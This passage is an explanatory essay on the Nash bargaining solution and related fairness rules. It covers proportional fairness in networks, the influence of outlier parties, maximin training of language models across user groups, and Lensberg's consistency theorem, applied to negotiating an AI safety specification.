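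Kaneko extended the theorem to a continuum of people in 1981. *Reformulation of the Nash social welfare function for a continuum of individuals* (Kaneko, 1984) shortened the proof and showed that it does not need the continuity axiom.

### Garrabrant's defence of geometric averaging

In *Geometric Rationality* (2022), the mathematician Scott Garrabrant defends the rule by imagining a person who does not know which member of the population they will be. A utilitarian in this position maximizes average utility, and an egalitarian maximizes the utility of whoever is worst off. Both need to know how to scale different people's utilities, and Garrabrant sees no principled way to do this. He finds it more promising to look for a zero point for each person and a probability of being that person.

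Without a principled scale for utilities, both the utilitarian and egalitarian rules are open to abuse. Someone with enormous utilities dominates the utilitarian sum, while someone whose utilities are always tiny dominates the egalitarian minimum, because raising them slightly outweighs almost any loss to others. Rescaling can put anyone in either position, but it has no effect on the Nash solution.

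Garrabrant then shows that there is always a scale on which utilitarians and egalitarians can agree. It is the scale from the proof of Nash's theorem, on which everyone gains 1 at the Nash outcome and no feasible outcome has an average gain above 1. The Nash outcome therefore maximizes both the average and the minimum. In fact, it maximizes every power mean with q of 1 or less, since none of these is larger than the ordinary average.

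This result supports the Nash solution less strongly than it appears to, because the scale depends on the Nash outcome and so changes whenever the feasible set does. A utilitarian who believes that one person really suffers twice as much as another has no reason to adopt that scale.

Geometric averaging also conflicts with the standard theory of rational choice. Suppose two parties can have (1, 0), (0, 1) or a coin toss between them. Either outcome alone has a geometric mean of 0. Under the coin toss each party expects to gain 1/2, so the geometric mean is 1/2. The rule therefore ranks the toss strictly above both of its possible results, which someone who maximizes expected utility would never do. Garrabrant thinks the standard theory needs to change. The ranking is easy to understand as fairness, since the toss gives both parties a chance.

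The example works because it takes the geometric average only across people and the arithmetic average across each person's own prospects. Harwood's *Geometric Averaging in Consequentialist Ethics* argues instead for using the geometric average across uncertain outcomes. Doing that for each party here would make the coin toss worth nothing to either.

### Does the rule favour the worse off?

Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. The marginal weight of 1/g is a precise rule of a similar kind, but it depends on g, a party's gain over disagreement, rather than on how well off the party is.

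Suppose that well-being is comparable between people, and that without an agreement a rich party has 100 units and a poor party has 1. An agreement would create 10 more units for them to share. The Nash solution gives each of them 5, so they end up with 105 and 6. A prioritarian who applied the logarithm to well-being itself would give all 10 to the poor party, because even at 11 units the poor party would have a weight of 1/11, compared with 1/100 for the rich party.

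A good fallback can even make the rich party count as the worse-off one. If an agreement leaves the rich party with 100.1 and the poor party with 3, their gains over their fallbacks of 100 and 1 are 0.1 and 2. The rule then weights a small further benefit to the rich party 20 times as heavily as the same benefit to the poor party.

The random dictator policy that Dalrymple proposes as a disagreement point could have a similar effect. Suppose a person gets a utility of 1 if someone who shares their views decides and 0 otherwise. A member of a 90% majority then has a fallback of 0.9 and can gain at most 0.1, while a member of the other 10% can gain up to 0.9. If a compromise gives both people half of their largest possible gain, the majority member has nine times the marginal weight of the minority member.

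One reply is to measure gains from a common floor, such as a state of destitution equally bad for anyone. If the floor is 0 for both the rich and the poor party, their gains are their levels of well-being, and the rule gives all 10 new units to the poor party. Kaneko and Nakamura's origin can serve as such a floor because it is not what would happen if talks failed.

But a party can still refuse to sign if its actual fallback is better than the offer. If the agreement could also redistribute what the parties already have, the rule would split all 111 units equally and leave the rich party with 55.5 instead of 100. An arbitrator can require that nobody end up below their actual fallback, which brings back the outcome (100, 11). The rich party then gains nothing from the agreement, so it still has no reason to sign.

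A common floor also does not solve the problem of units. Whether a party gains 0.01 or 1 depends on the units used to measure its utility, so calling the party with the smaller number worse off makes no sense unless the units are comparable. If they are comparable, the argument that singled out the logarithm no longer applies, and a prioritarian could just as well choose q = −1 or q = 0.5. The prioritarian reading therefore requires the comparisons that the Nash solution was meant to avoid.

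Without such comparisons, the Nash product gives equal weight to equal percentage improvements. This may be reasonable when people start from very different positions. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* suggests that relative gains may then be more meaningful than absolute levels of utility.

### Proportional fairness in communication networks

Network engineers use the same rule, often for very large numbers of users, under the name proportional fairness. The mathematician Frank Kelly proposed it in the 1990s for sharing the capacity of data networks. A set of transmission rates is proportionally fair if switching to any other feasible set would change users' rates by percentages that add up to zero or less. This is also the test for the Nash solution when each user's gain is its rate and the disagreement point is no connection.

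*Fair End-to-End Window-Based Congestion Control* (Mo and Walrand, 2000) discusses a network with two links in a row. User 1 sends data over both links, while users 2 and 3 use one link each. If each link can carry one unit, maximizing the smallest rate (the maximin rule) gives everyone 1/2. Maximizing the total gives user 1 nothing and the others 1 each. Proportional fairness gives user 1 a rate of 1/3 and the others 2/3 each, because every unit that user 1 sends takes capacity from two other users. With 99 links in a row and one local user on each, user 1 would get 1/100 under proportional fairness and still 1/2 under the maximin rule.

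Mo and Walrand say it is controversial which of these divisions is fair. They introduced a parameter α that covers all of them. Setting α = 0 maximizes the total, α = 1 gives proportional fairness, and increasing α further approaches maximin. This is the power-mean family again, with α = 1 − q. *Fairness Scheduling for Coded Caching in Multi-AP Wireless Local Area Networks* (2026) calls it widely used.

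Users can reach the proportionally fair outcome without a central planner who knows everyone's preferences. *Rate control in communication networks* (Kelly, Maulloo and Tan, 1998) analyses algorithms in which each user adjusts its own rate in response to congestion. *Mathematical modelling of the Internet* (Kelly) describes a version in which a user's rate rises steadily and falls in proportion to the congestion signals it receives, which act as a price for using each link. The rates settle where each user's rate equals its weight divided by the total price along its route. These rates maximize the weighted sum of log rates minus the cost of congestion.

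With equal weights, every user in effect spends the same amount. Economists have a similar result for dividing goods such as land or time. Caragiannis and colleagues note that if people value such goods in proportion to the amount they get, maximizing the product gives them exactly what they would buy in a market where everyone has the same budget.

Internet traffic has not always followed this rule. Kelly calculates that TCP, the protocol that controls most sending rates, behaved at the turn of the century roughly as if each user's utility were proportional to −1/x, where x is that user's sending rate. This corresponds to q = −1, with less weight for users whose data takes longer to make a round trip.

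Mobile networks apply proportional fairness more directly. *Energy Efficient Downlink mMIMO Using Dynamic Antenna and Power Adaptation* (2026) describes the widely adopted scheduler, which gives each block of spectrum to the user with the highest ratio of current possible rate to recent average rate. For example, a user who has averaged 1 megabit per second and could now get 2 has a ratio of 2, and receives the block ahead of a user who has averaged 10 and could now get 12, a ratio of 1.2. Dividing by the average rate applies the marginal weight 1/g, which the scheduler recalculates many times a second. *Radio Resource Management for the Uplink of Hybrid Beamforming Systems* (2026) uses the geometric mean of users' rates to judge how well such a scheduler performs.

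The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single user who receives nothing makes the whole sum minus infinity. *Rethinking Fractional Programming for Joint Uplink Scheduling and Power Control* (2026) replaces zero rates with 10⁻¹² to keep the sum finite, but each unserved user still lowers it by about 27.6.

These networks show that the rule can work for many users at once, but the hardest questions about bargaining among people do not arise in them. Every user's rate is measured in bits per second, and having no connection is an obvious zero for everyone. A safety specification would have no such common unit, and the people writing it would have to choose the zero.

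## Outliers and hard-to-satisfy parties

Any large population includes people who want the opposite of what almost everyone else wants, and people whom hardly any proposal would satisfy. A common worry is that one such party could dominate the bargaining outcome, and under the Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions it can. Under the Nash solution, however, one party in a million can change the outcome only slightly, unless it has nothing to gain.

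### One party against all the others

Suppose n parties have to agree on a number x between 0 and 1. One party gains x, and each of the others gains 1 − x. For example, x could be the share of airtime that a public broadcaster gives to a programme that only one viewer likes.

Suppose n − 1 parties each gain 1 − x and a lone party gains x, where x is between 0 and 1. The sum of the gains is (n − 1)(1 − x) + x. With three or more parties, this is largest at x = 0, so maximizing the sum leaves the lone party with nothing. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the gains, (1 − x)^(n−1) · x. The derivative of the product's logarithm is 1/x − (n − 1)/(1 − x), which is zero at x = 1/n. Because every party's largest possible gain is 1, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the same as the egalitarian solution, which equalizes the gains at x = 1/2 for every n.

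Among a million parties, the lone party therefore makes each of the others lose a millionth of its possible gain under the Nash solution, and half of it under the other two solutions. The lexicographic versions give the same result, because at x = 1/2 no party can gain without another losing.

The egalitarian outcome also depends on units. If the arbitrator records the lone party's gain as 0.01x, gains are equal when 1 − x = 0.01x, or x ≈ 0.99, so the lone party gets almost everything it wants. The table shows the value of x that each rule picks when 100 parties face one.

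| Rule | Lone party's gain recorded as x | Recorded as 0.01·x | Recorded as 1,000·x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Nash | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Egalitarian | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.001 |

If k parties share the lone party's view, the Nash solution moves to x = k/n, while the other two bargaining rules stay at 1/2. In *Fair mixing*, Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017) study a more general version in which each party likes or dislikes each of several options. A party's utility is the probability, or the share of time, that goes to options it likes. They prove that under the Nash rule, a group with identical preferences gets options it likes at least in proportion to its size, so if the group is 10% of the parties, it gets them at least 10% of the time.

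Aziz and colleagues' egalitarian rule, leximin, treats such a group the same as one person. They think this makes sense for a club that must offer every member some important training, but they reject it for dividing a public budget or broadcasting time, where they think a group's size should matter.

### How much one party can cost the rest

The Nash solution limits the influence of a lone party in every bargaining problem, not only in this example. At the Nash outcome g, no feasible alternative h has a positive average percentage effect on the parties' gains. It follows that

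h₁/g₁ + h₂/g₂ + … + hₙ/gₙ ≤ n.

Suppose the set of feasible gains is convex, and let gᵢ be party i's gain over disagreement under the Nash solution. Let hᵢ be its gain under party 1's favourite outcome among those that leave nobody below disagreement. The n ratios hᵢ/gᵢ sum to at most n and none is negative, so h₁/g₁ is at most n. Party 1 therefore gets at least 1/n of its largest possible gain, and the same argument applies to every other party.

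Let h be an outcome the other parties would choose if they ignored party 1's wishes but left it no worse off than under disagreement. The other n − 1 terms add up to at most n, so their average is at most n/(n − 1). With a million parties, ignoring party 1 would raise the others' gains by at most 0.0001% on average, however extreme party 1's preferences are.

The limit does not apply if everything the others want would leave party 1 worse off than no deal. Party 1 can then refuse to sign under all three bargaining solutions. The limit also takes the disagreement point as given, so it would not restrain the fanatics in the objection to Dalrymple's random dictator policy.

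### The veto at zero gain

The Nash rule picks the option with the largest product of gains, and that product is zero if any party gains nothing. Suppose option A gives 999,999 parties a gain of 1 and one party a gain of 0, while option B gives all million parties a gain of 0.000001. If the parties must choose one of these outright, the Nash rule picks B.

Allowing a lottery between A and B removes almost all of this loss. The Nash solution then gives B a probability of about one in a million and A the rest. The lone party's expected gain is tiny but positive, and everyone else keeps about 99.9999% of what they would get from A.

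Lotteries do not help if a party gains nothing from any proposal. The product of the parties' gains is therefore zero for every outcome, so the Nash rule cannot rank them. The standard theory assumes this case does not occur. Caragiannis and colleagues call a similar case highly unlikely in practice, but they have small groups in mind. Their method runs on Spliddit, a website for dividing goods, where the average division involves about three people.

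A large population is likely to include at least one party that gains from no proposal. If each party independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being in that position, the probability that a million parties include at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. With ten million parties, the probability is about 99.995%.

The egalitarian solution fails too, because it gives every party the same gain, so if one party can gain nothing, the others get nothing either. Leximin leaves that party at zero and raises the others. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also works, because it gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain, and any fraction of zero is zero.

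### Gains just above zero

A party with a very small positive gain has much less influence than a party with none. Suppose one option gives a single party a gain of δ and 999,999 others a gain of 1, while another gives all million parties 0.99999. The Nash rule selects the option with the larger sum of log gains, which is log δ for the first and about −10 for the second. It therefore selects the second only if δ is below about 0.000045. Even if δ were 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the rule would not raise that party's gain to the others' level if this reduced everyone else's gain by more than about 0.023%.

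A group of hard-to-satisfy parties can matter much more than one. Suppose 1% of the parties have a gain of 0.01 and the rest have a gain of 1. A party's marginal weight is 1 divided by its gain, so each member of the small group has 100 times the weight of anyone else, and together they hold just over half of the total weight. The rule would take 0.0001 from each of the other 99% to give 0.0001 to each member of the group, although the majority loses 99 units for every unit the group receives.

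Whether this is fair depends on why the group's gains are small. Its members may be in great need, have expensive tastes, or be lying about how hard they are to satisfy. The Nash product does not distinguish between these cases.

### Remedies and their costs

A floor guarantees each party some fraction of its largest possible gain before the rule optimizes anything else. With n parties, the highest floor that is always feasible is 1/n. An equal lottery over everyone's favourite outcomes achieves it, and n parties competing for a single unit cannot all have more. The Nash solution already guarantees this much, so a floor can change its outcome only if it is higher than 1/n. A higher floor can greatly reduce other parties' gains. In the one-against-many example, a 10% floor takes almost a tenth of everyone else's gain to help one party. A higher floor can also be infeasible, as a 10% floor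 is when eleven parties compete for one unit.

*Projection Optimization* (2025) applies floors to language models with several objectives by requiring the reward on every objective to exceed a threshold. The ideal threshold is the highest value that any model's lowest reward could reach. The paper proves that if the threshold is off by d, the resulting model's lowest reward falls short of this ideal by at most (√m + 1)·d, where m is the number of objectives. The factor grows from about 2.4 for two objectives to 1,001 for a million, so the guarantee is weak at that scale unless the threshold is almost exactly right.

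Another remedy is to add a constant c to every gain and maximize the sum of log(g + c). No party's marginal weight can then exceed 1/c, and a gain of zero no longer makes the sum minus infinity. With c = 0.01, reducing one party's gain from 1 to 0 counts about as much as reducing the gains of a million parties by 0.0005% each.

The constant can leave small minorities with nothing. In the one-against-many example, the rule picks x = (1 − (n − 2)c)/n, or zero if that is negative. With c = 0.01, the lone party gets nothing once there are 102 parties or more. Protecting a lone party in a larger population requires a smaller c, which brings back the very large weights. With a large c, the rule approximates maximizing the utilitarian sum.

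Adding the same constant to everyone's gain also gives up scale invariance, because 0.01 means something different in each party's units. The arbitrator could instead add a fixed fraction of each party's largest possible gain. That restores scale invariance but violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, for the same reason the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution does.

If every possible outcome leaves someone with zero utility, the product of utilities is always zero and can't be used to rank the outcomes. Caragiannis and colleagues therefore first find the largest set of people who can all have positive utility at once, then maximize the product of utilities within that set. Everyone outside the set gets nothing. When goods are indivisible, the choice between equally large sets is arbitrary. For example, if two siblings inherit one painting, the method could give it to either of them.

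Lotteries remove this arbitrariness. If each of several parties can gain from some outcome that leaves nobody worse off than disagreement would, a lottery over those outcomes gives all of them a positive expected gain. The largest set then leaves out only parties that cannot gain from any such outcome.

Excluding a party that is indifferent to every proposal does not harm it. But a party that every proposal would harm blocks any deal if the arbitrator still requires that no party receive less than its disagreement payoff, and if the arbitrator drops that requirement, the others can impose a loss on it. Counting the parties that can gain does not settle whether the arbitrator should keep the requirement.

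Trimming means ignoring the parties with the smallest gains, such as the lowest 1%. This removes the veto, but the people most likely to need protection also lose it. Suppose one option gives everyone a gain of 1, and another gives 99% of the parties 1.01 and the rest nothing. A rule that trims the lowest 1% selects the second option. In the one-against-many example, trimming a single party gives x = 0, as maximizing the sum does.

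A lottery that gives an extreme party's programme a one-in-a-million chance of adoption may be fair before the draw, but the outcome may be unacceptable to everyone else if that programme is drawn. Aziz and colleagues recommend mixing options for frequent, low-stakes decisions, where a mixture can be a division of time or money. For rare, high-stakes decisions, they consider a single outcome ideal and randomizing second best.

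Simple lotteries can also be very inefficient in large groups. Aziz and colleagues analyse a rule that gives each of n parties control over 1/n of the probability. Each party puts its share on the most widely supported of the options it likes. The rule does well in their simulations with few parties, but they also construct cases in which a different lottery would multiply everyone's utility by about a third of the cube root of n. With a million parties, that is a factor of about 33.

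### Maximin training of language models

The usual way of training a language model on human judgments tends to ignore outliers. With only two candidate answers, the Borda ranking that Halpern and colleagues describe puts the majority's choice first, however strongly the minority objects.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) started a line of research that applies the maximin criterion instead. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual training method. The procedure first sorts users into groups and fits a reward model to each group to predict what its members prefer. It assigns each user to the group whose reward model best fits that user's choices, refits the models, and repeats until the groups stop changing. It then trains the language model in many small steps, each of which improves the expected reward of the group that currently has the lowest, with a penalty for moving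 too far from the original model.

A small experiment used GPT-2 to write film reviews. In the training data, 80% of users preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Ordinary training produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while maximin training produced reviews that were positive and short. The two preferences are compatible, so the result does not show how maximin training works when preferences directly conflict, as in the one-against-many example.

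A larger experiment used the model Tulu2-7B and had GPT-4 simulate users from two groups. When the groups were equally large, a single reward model predicted 70% of one group's choices correctly. When the other group was ten times as large, the figure fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing.

In a test with another pair of groups, GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers with the original model's. Ordinary training with a ten-to-one majority won 56.0% of comparisons by the majority's standards and 45.0% by the minority's. Maximin training won 57.8% and 55.6%, so the minority gained with no visible loss to the majority. But the test used only 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about seven percentage points.

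The method also depends on where each group's reward scale has its zero, a weakness that bargaining theory helps to explain. Comparisons between answers show only differences in reward. Adding 5 to all of one group's rewards would not change any predicted choice, but it could change which group has the lowest reward and so which group the training favours. A disagreement point would fix the zero, and it could be each group's reward from the original model, much as Han and colleagues measure each group's improvement over a simple baseline.

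The group with the lowest reward may not be the one in greatest need. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) prove in *SharedRep-RLHF* that, in their version of the problem, the lowest-reward group is the one whose preferences imply the most evenly spread distribution over answers. An even spread can mean that the group's members don't care much which answer they get.

Mukherjee and colleagues also repeated the film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes. Maximin training served the minority worse as it shrank, because the method learns each group's preferences only from that group's data. The minority's results came close to the majority's only when its share reached about 20%. Their alternative uses everyone's data to learn features of preferences that all groups share, and then learns how much weight each group gives them. It raised win rates by up to 20% compared with *MaxMin-RLHF*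 in experiments on sentiment, mathematical reasoning and dialogue.

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, compared three training rules on two opinion surveys. They trained models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters to predict how people answer survey questions, or to rank the answers by popularity. Each model had to give one response for all groups, which were countries in one survey and American demographic groups in the other. Another model estimated how well the response matched each group's answers, giving the group a score between 0 and 1.

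The researchers trained on the average score, on the minimum score, and with their own adaptive rule, also called APPA. This rule gives more weight to groups that have scored poorly but always gives the others some weight. A group whose running average is 0.1 lower than another's gets about 2.7 times as much weight. Once the groups' scores are almost equal, training returns to the plain average. The table gives the mean score across groups, followed by the worst group's score.

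| Model and task | Average | Minimum | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, predicting answers by country | 0.839 / 0.812 | 0.834 / 0.808 | 0.861 / 0.843 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, predicting answers by country | 0.726 / 0.706 | 0.810 / 0.786 | 0.824 / 0.809 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ranking answers by country | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.536 / 0.487 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ranking answers by US group | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.434 / 0.294 | 0.499 / 0.285 |

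Training on the minimum did not always help the worst-off group. Two of the three models predicted the worst-served country's answers less well than they did with plain averaging, though the differences are tiny and the scores have no error ranges. In the ranking task, training on the minimum raised the worst group's score for every model, but it also lowered the mean considerably for Llama.

An exact maximin solution could never have a lower minimum than another feasible outcome, so these shortfalls come from the training process. Srewa and colleagues point out that training on the minimum discards the information in the other groups' scores, and that learning can stall once the worst group improves. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveys a wider range of fairness methods, including one based on Nash bargaining, and concludes that their behaviour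 depends strongly on the welfare function chosen.

Some groups remain harder to satisfy even when they do not have to share a model. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) describes training a separate model for each demographic group on a matched budget. Every group's results improved, but the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups widened on every demographic dimension. Low-income and never-married people started almost level with the groups they were compared with and ended up the best served.

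A party can be hard to satisfy partly because a good outcome for it is hard to find. Kim and Choi (2026), in *To Go Far, Go Together*, trained simulated robots for populations of 12 and 100 artificial users, who differed in the speed, energy use or height they preferred. Each user received a separate control policy, so no user's gain required another's loss, but standard training still served some users poorly because it could not find behaviour that suited them.

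Kim and Choi instead used policies trained for easily satisfied users as starting points for the others. Average satisfaction was 1.2 to 2.1 times that of the best alternative method, and much of the improvement went to users whom standard training had served badly. A party that seems impossible to satisfy may therefore have more to gain than the arbitrator calculates. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, underestimating that party's largest possible gain would reduce its share.

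The worst group's score can be misleading. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) examines attempts to raise it by choosing the best of several prompts, without retraining. On a dataset of online comments, the apparent gain could have been due to chance. On a multilingual test for toxic language, results for Amharic improved, but the worst group's score hid this because a different group became the worst. The paper recommends also reporting the gain for the group that scored worst at the start.

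## Settling part of the bargain separately

A large population would rarely settle everything at once. Some parties would finish early, and others might later want to reopen their part of the agreement. A bargaining rule is consistent if reopening a part never changes the result.

Suppose a rule picks an outcome for the whole group, and some parties' gains are then fixed at the levels in that outcome. The remaining parties bargain again over what is left, under the same rule and with the same disagreement point. If the rule is consistent, they end up with the gains they already had. Older papers call consistency "stability". Of the three main solutions, only the Nash solution is consistent.

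### A three-party example

Suppose three parties divide one unit and party 1 can use at most half of it, so g₁ + g₂ + g₃ ≤ 1 and g₁ ≤ 1/2. The Nash solution gives each party 1/3. If party 3 keeps its 1/3, the other two have 2/3 left to divide, and the Nash solution again gives them 1/3 each. The same thing happens in every problem, because once g₃ is fixed, the outcome that maximizes g₁ × g₂ × g₃ also maximizes g₁ × g₂.

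The largest possible gains are 1/2, 1 and 1, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party 40% of its largest gain, and the outcome is (0.2, 0.4, 0.4). If party 3 keeps its 0.4, the other two have 0.6 left to divide. Party 1's largest possible gain is still 0.5, but party 2's has dropped from 1 to 0.6. The solution now gives them about 0.273 and 0.327, so party 1 gains at party 2's expense. If every pair kept reopening its part in turn, the gains would settle at about (0.281, 0.360, 0.360), which differs from the solution for the three parties together.

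Lensberg (1985), in *Stability, Collective Choice and Separable Welfare*, describes a bricklayer, a carpenter and a painter who ask an arbitrator to divide the payment for a house. The bricklayer finishes, collects the agreed share and leaves. The carpenter then refuses to start without a larger share of the rest. If the carpenter is party 1 in the example above and the bricklayer is party 3, an arbitrator who uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution has to side with the carpenter. Serrano and Shimomura, in *Beyond Nash Bargaining Theory*, compare a consistent rule to a court whose rulings no one can gain by appealing.

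The egalitarian solution passes the test in this example but fails in others. Suppose three parties can gain up to 1, 2 and 3 respectively, without affecting one another. The egalitarian solution gives each of them 1, but if party 1 takes its 1 and leaves, the solution gives the other two 2 each. Leximin is consistent, and it gives (1, 2, 3) from the start.

The limited form of consistency that Driesen uses for the lexicographic Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions depends on how the remaining parties' largest possible gains change. If party 1 leaves with 0.2 in the three-party example, the largest possible gains of parties 2 and 3 both fall from 1 to 0.8, and each of them still gets 0.4. Consistency can fail when the largest gains fall in different proportions.

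### From pairs to larger subgroups

The economist John Harsanyi introduced the two-party version of consistency in 1959. He argued that a tentative agreement cannot last if one party expects to win a concession from another while everyone else's gains stay the same. So the agreement must give each pair what the two would settle on by themselves, with the other parties' gains held fixed. Harsanyi showed that a rule that meets this condition and uses the Nash solution for two parties must also use it for larger groups, provided the rule is continuous, meaning that similar problems have similar outcomes.

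The percentage test for the Nash solution helps explain this. At the Nash outcome, as Serrano and Shimomura put it, any two parties can trade 1% of one's gain for 1% of the other's. If the boundary of the feasible set is smooth, these pairwise rates determine its slope in every direction, so an outcome that passes the test for every pair also passes it for the whole group.

If the boundary has corners, an outcome can pass for every pair and still be far from the Nash solution. In the earlier example, a lone party gains x and each of the other n − 1 parties gains 1 − x, and the Nash solution is x = 1/n. If x = 1/2 instead and the lone party bargains again with one opponent while the rest keep their gains of 1/2, neither gain changes, because the two-party Nash solution would not give the opponent more than 1/2. Any smaller positive x also passes, because the lone party cannot get more from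 one opponent without also taking it from the others. Thomson (2020), in *Reconciling Consistency and Continuity*, gives a three-party version of this example.

With a million parties, an arbitrator who checked only pairs could therefore give the lone party half of what it wants instead of a millionth. Checking larger subgroups narrows the range of outcomes that pass. If the lone party bargains again with k opponents, the outcome passes only if that party gets at most 1/(k + 1) of what it wants.

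### Lensberg's theorem

Lensberg saw no reason why a dissatisfied party should challenge only one other party at a time, and extended Harsanyi's condition to subgroups of any size. This gives the form of consistency defined at the start of the section. With it, Lensberg no longer had to assume that pairs use the Nash solution, and proved that the Nash solution is the only rule that is Pareto optimal, anonymous, scale invariant and consistent.

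Anonymity means the outcome does not depend on who the parties are, so two groups of the same size with the same feasible set get the same gains. The theorem concerns rules that apply to every finite group drawn from an unlimited supply of potential parties.

The main step of the proof is to show that such a rule must choose the Nash outcome when there are two parties. Scale invariance lets us choose units in which that outcome is (1, 1). As in the proof of Nash's theorem, the gains in any feasible outcome then sum to at most 2.

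The next step is a larger problem with n parties arranged in a circle. For each pair of neighbours, it includes a copy of the two-party problem in which everyone else gains 1. It also allows free disposal and all lotteries among these outcomes. Every party has the same role, so anonymity and Pareto optimality require the rule to choose (1, …, 1). If fixing every gain at 1 except those of parties 1 and 2 leaves exactly the original two-party problem, consistency requires the rule to choose (1, 1) there too.

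The remaining set may be slightly too large, because lotteries among the copies can create new outcomes for parties 1 and 2. Suppose the boundary of the two-party set runs from (1, 1) to (2, 0), and party 2 can never gain more than 1. In the remaining set, party 2 can gain up to 1.5 with three parties in the circle and up to 1 + 1/(n − 1) with n parties, so the excess shrinks as the circle grows. If the boundary runs straight through (1, 1) for some distance on both sides, a large enough circle removes the excess. For a straight stretch from (0.9, 1.1) to (1.1, 0.9), eleven parties are enough.

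If the boundary is curved, Lensberg adds a third party who can gain at most 1. When this party gains exactly 1, the other two face the original problem. If the rule didn't choose (1, 1) in that problem, consistency would prevent it from choosing (1, 1, 1) in the three-party one, so it would have to give party 1 or party 2 more than 1. But Lensberg builds the three-party set so that, with that party's gain fixed, the other two face a boundary that is straight around equal gains. The first step makes their gains equal, and the same argument for another pair makes all three equal. The rule must therefore choose (1, 1, 1), a contradiction. A similar construction extends the result from two parties to any number.

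### What consistency replaces

Lensberg's axioms are the same as Nash's, except that consistency replaces independence of irrelevant alternatives and anonymity replaces the weaker axiom of symmetry. Independence has always been the most disputed of Nash's axioms. According to *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, Nash himself expressed misgivings about it in 1953, and Luce and Raiffa objected in 1957 that removing outcomes can favour one party over another.

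Suppose two parties' gains can sum to at most 2, and a new cap prevents party 2 from gaining more than 1. The Nash solution stays at (1, 1), which gives party 2 the most the cap allows, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves to (1.333, 0.667). The choice between the two solutions is still disputed, and *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) studies rules that lie between them.

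Lensberg considers consistency easier to accept than independence, because consistency rests on whether individual parties would want to reopen a deal, while independence treats the group as a single rational decision maker. Lensberg concludes that the Nash solution depends less on independence than people often think.

Lensberg's own results limit this defence, because consistency, Pareto optimality and continuity together imply independence of irrelevant alternatives. Anyone who thinks the cap should reduce party 2's payoff must therefore give up one of the three. The two-party Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is continuous and Pareto optimal, but no extension of it to larger groups can keep both properties and also be consistent.

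### Changing the other assumptions

Instead of full Pareto optimality, the theorem needs only the requirement that a party bargaining alone gets its largest feasible gain. If everyone else's gains are fixed, a consistent rule must give the remaining party the most it can have. This holds for each party in turn, so nobody can gain without another losing. Lensberg and Thomson (1988), in *Characterizing the Nash bargaining solution without Pareto-Optimality*, drop even this requirement. The only rule this allows besides the Nash solution is the one that always selects disagreement.

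The assumption of an unlimited supply of parties matters more. Any real population is finite, and for a finite population Lensberg constructs a different rule that has all four properties. It agrees with the Nash solution except on problems with a particular kind of corner, where several outcomes pass every test and the rule picks one other than Nash's. The rule's outcome jumps at those problems, so requiring continuity excludes it. With continuity, the theorem holds with only three potential parties and requires consistency only for pairs. Thomson proves that a weaker form of continuity, which fits better with consistency, also leaves only the Nash solution.

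If individual monotonicity, in the form Imai uses, replaces scale invariance in Lensberg's theorem, leximin is the only rule that satisfies the axioms. Individual monotonicity conflicts with scale invariance because the Nash solution trades one party's gain for another's at a rate that depends on the shape of the feasible set, while leximin never makes such trades. Lensberg cites laboratory experiments in which bargainers with full information about the possible outcomes systematically violated scale invariance, which is some reason to doubt that the axiom describes how people bargain.

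Leximin is not continuous, which could be a serious drawback in practice. Suppose party 1 can gain up to 2 and party 2 up to 1, with no conflict between them. Leximin gives (2, 1). But if party 1's last unit of gain reduces party 2's gain even slightly, leximin gives both parties about 1. A small error in the data could therefore halve party 1's gain.

### Decentralized decisions

A problem in public administration motivated Lensberg. A society has many publicly owned or regulated firms, such as electricity companies, universities, airlines and broadcasters, each of which serves some of its members. Lensberg asks whether, if each firm must divide costs and benefits fairly among its own clients, these local decisions can agree with an overall idea of fairness. They cannot if the rule is inconsistent, because some firm would want to move away from the fair allocation even if society reached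 it.

To find out which rules avoid this, Lensberg drops anonymity and scale invariance. A rule is Pareto optimal, continuous and consistent for pairs if and only if it maximizes a sum

f₁(g₁) + f₂(g₂) + … + fₙ(gₙ),

where each party has its own increasing function, which stays the same whatever group the party belongs to. The functions must also curve in a way that leaves only one best outcome in each problem. Such a rule is called separable, because any subgroup can maximize its own terms and ignore the rest. With the Nash solution, every function is the logarithm.

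Moulin's derivation of the power means starts from a ranking of outcomes in which unaffected people do not count. Lensberg derives such a ranking from consistency instead of assuming it. If we also require equal treatment and invariance to a common change of scale, only the power means with q below 1 remain. The plain sum and the minimum are excluded because they can have several best outcomes. As before, only scale invariance singles out the Nash solution, so if people's utilities are comparable, consistency gives no reason to prefer the Nash solution to the square-root rule.

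With separability, each firm knows what to maximize, but it still needs to know how well off its clients are overall. Suppose a client gains 0.9 from other services and 0.1 from the electricity company. Under the Nash rule, the client's marginal weight is 1. If the company counted only the benefits it provides, it would use a weight of 10. Lensberg also warns that decentralized decisions may never reach the fair allocation. The theorem shows only that no firm has a reason to leave that allocation once it is reached.

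### Negotiating a specification in parts

Consistency would let some parties to a safety specification settle their differences separately. Suppose patients and hospitals want to renegotiate the rules for medical AI systems, and every change they consider leaves everyone else's gains the same. If the whole specification is at the Nash solution, maximizing the product of their own gains will return them to the terms they already had. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, one side could gain from reopening the talks.

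This guarantee applies only if the fixed gains are those the solution would assign in the full bargain. If party 3 in the three-party example secured 1/2 at the outset, the Nash solution would give the others 1/4 each, and consistency would not correct the early settlement.

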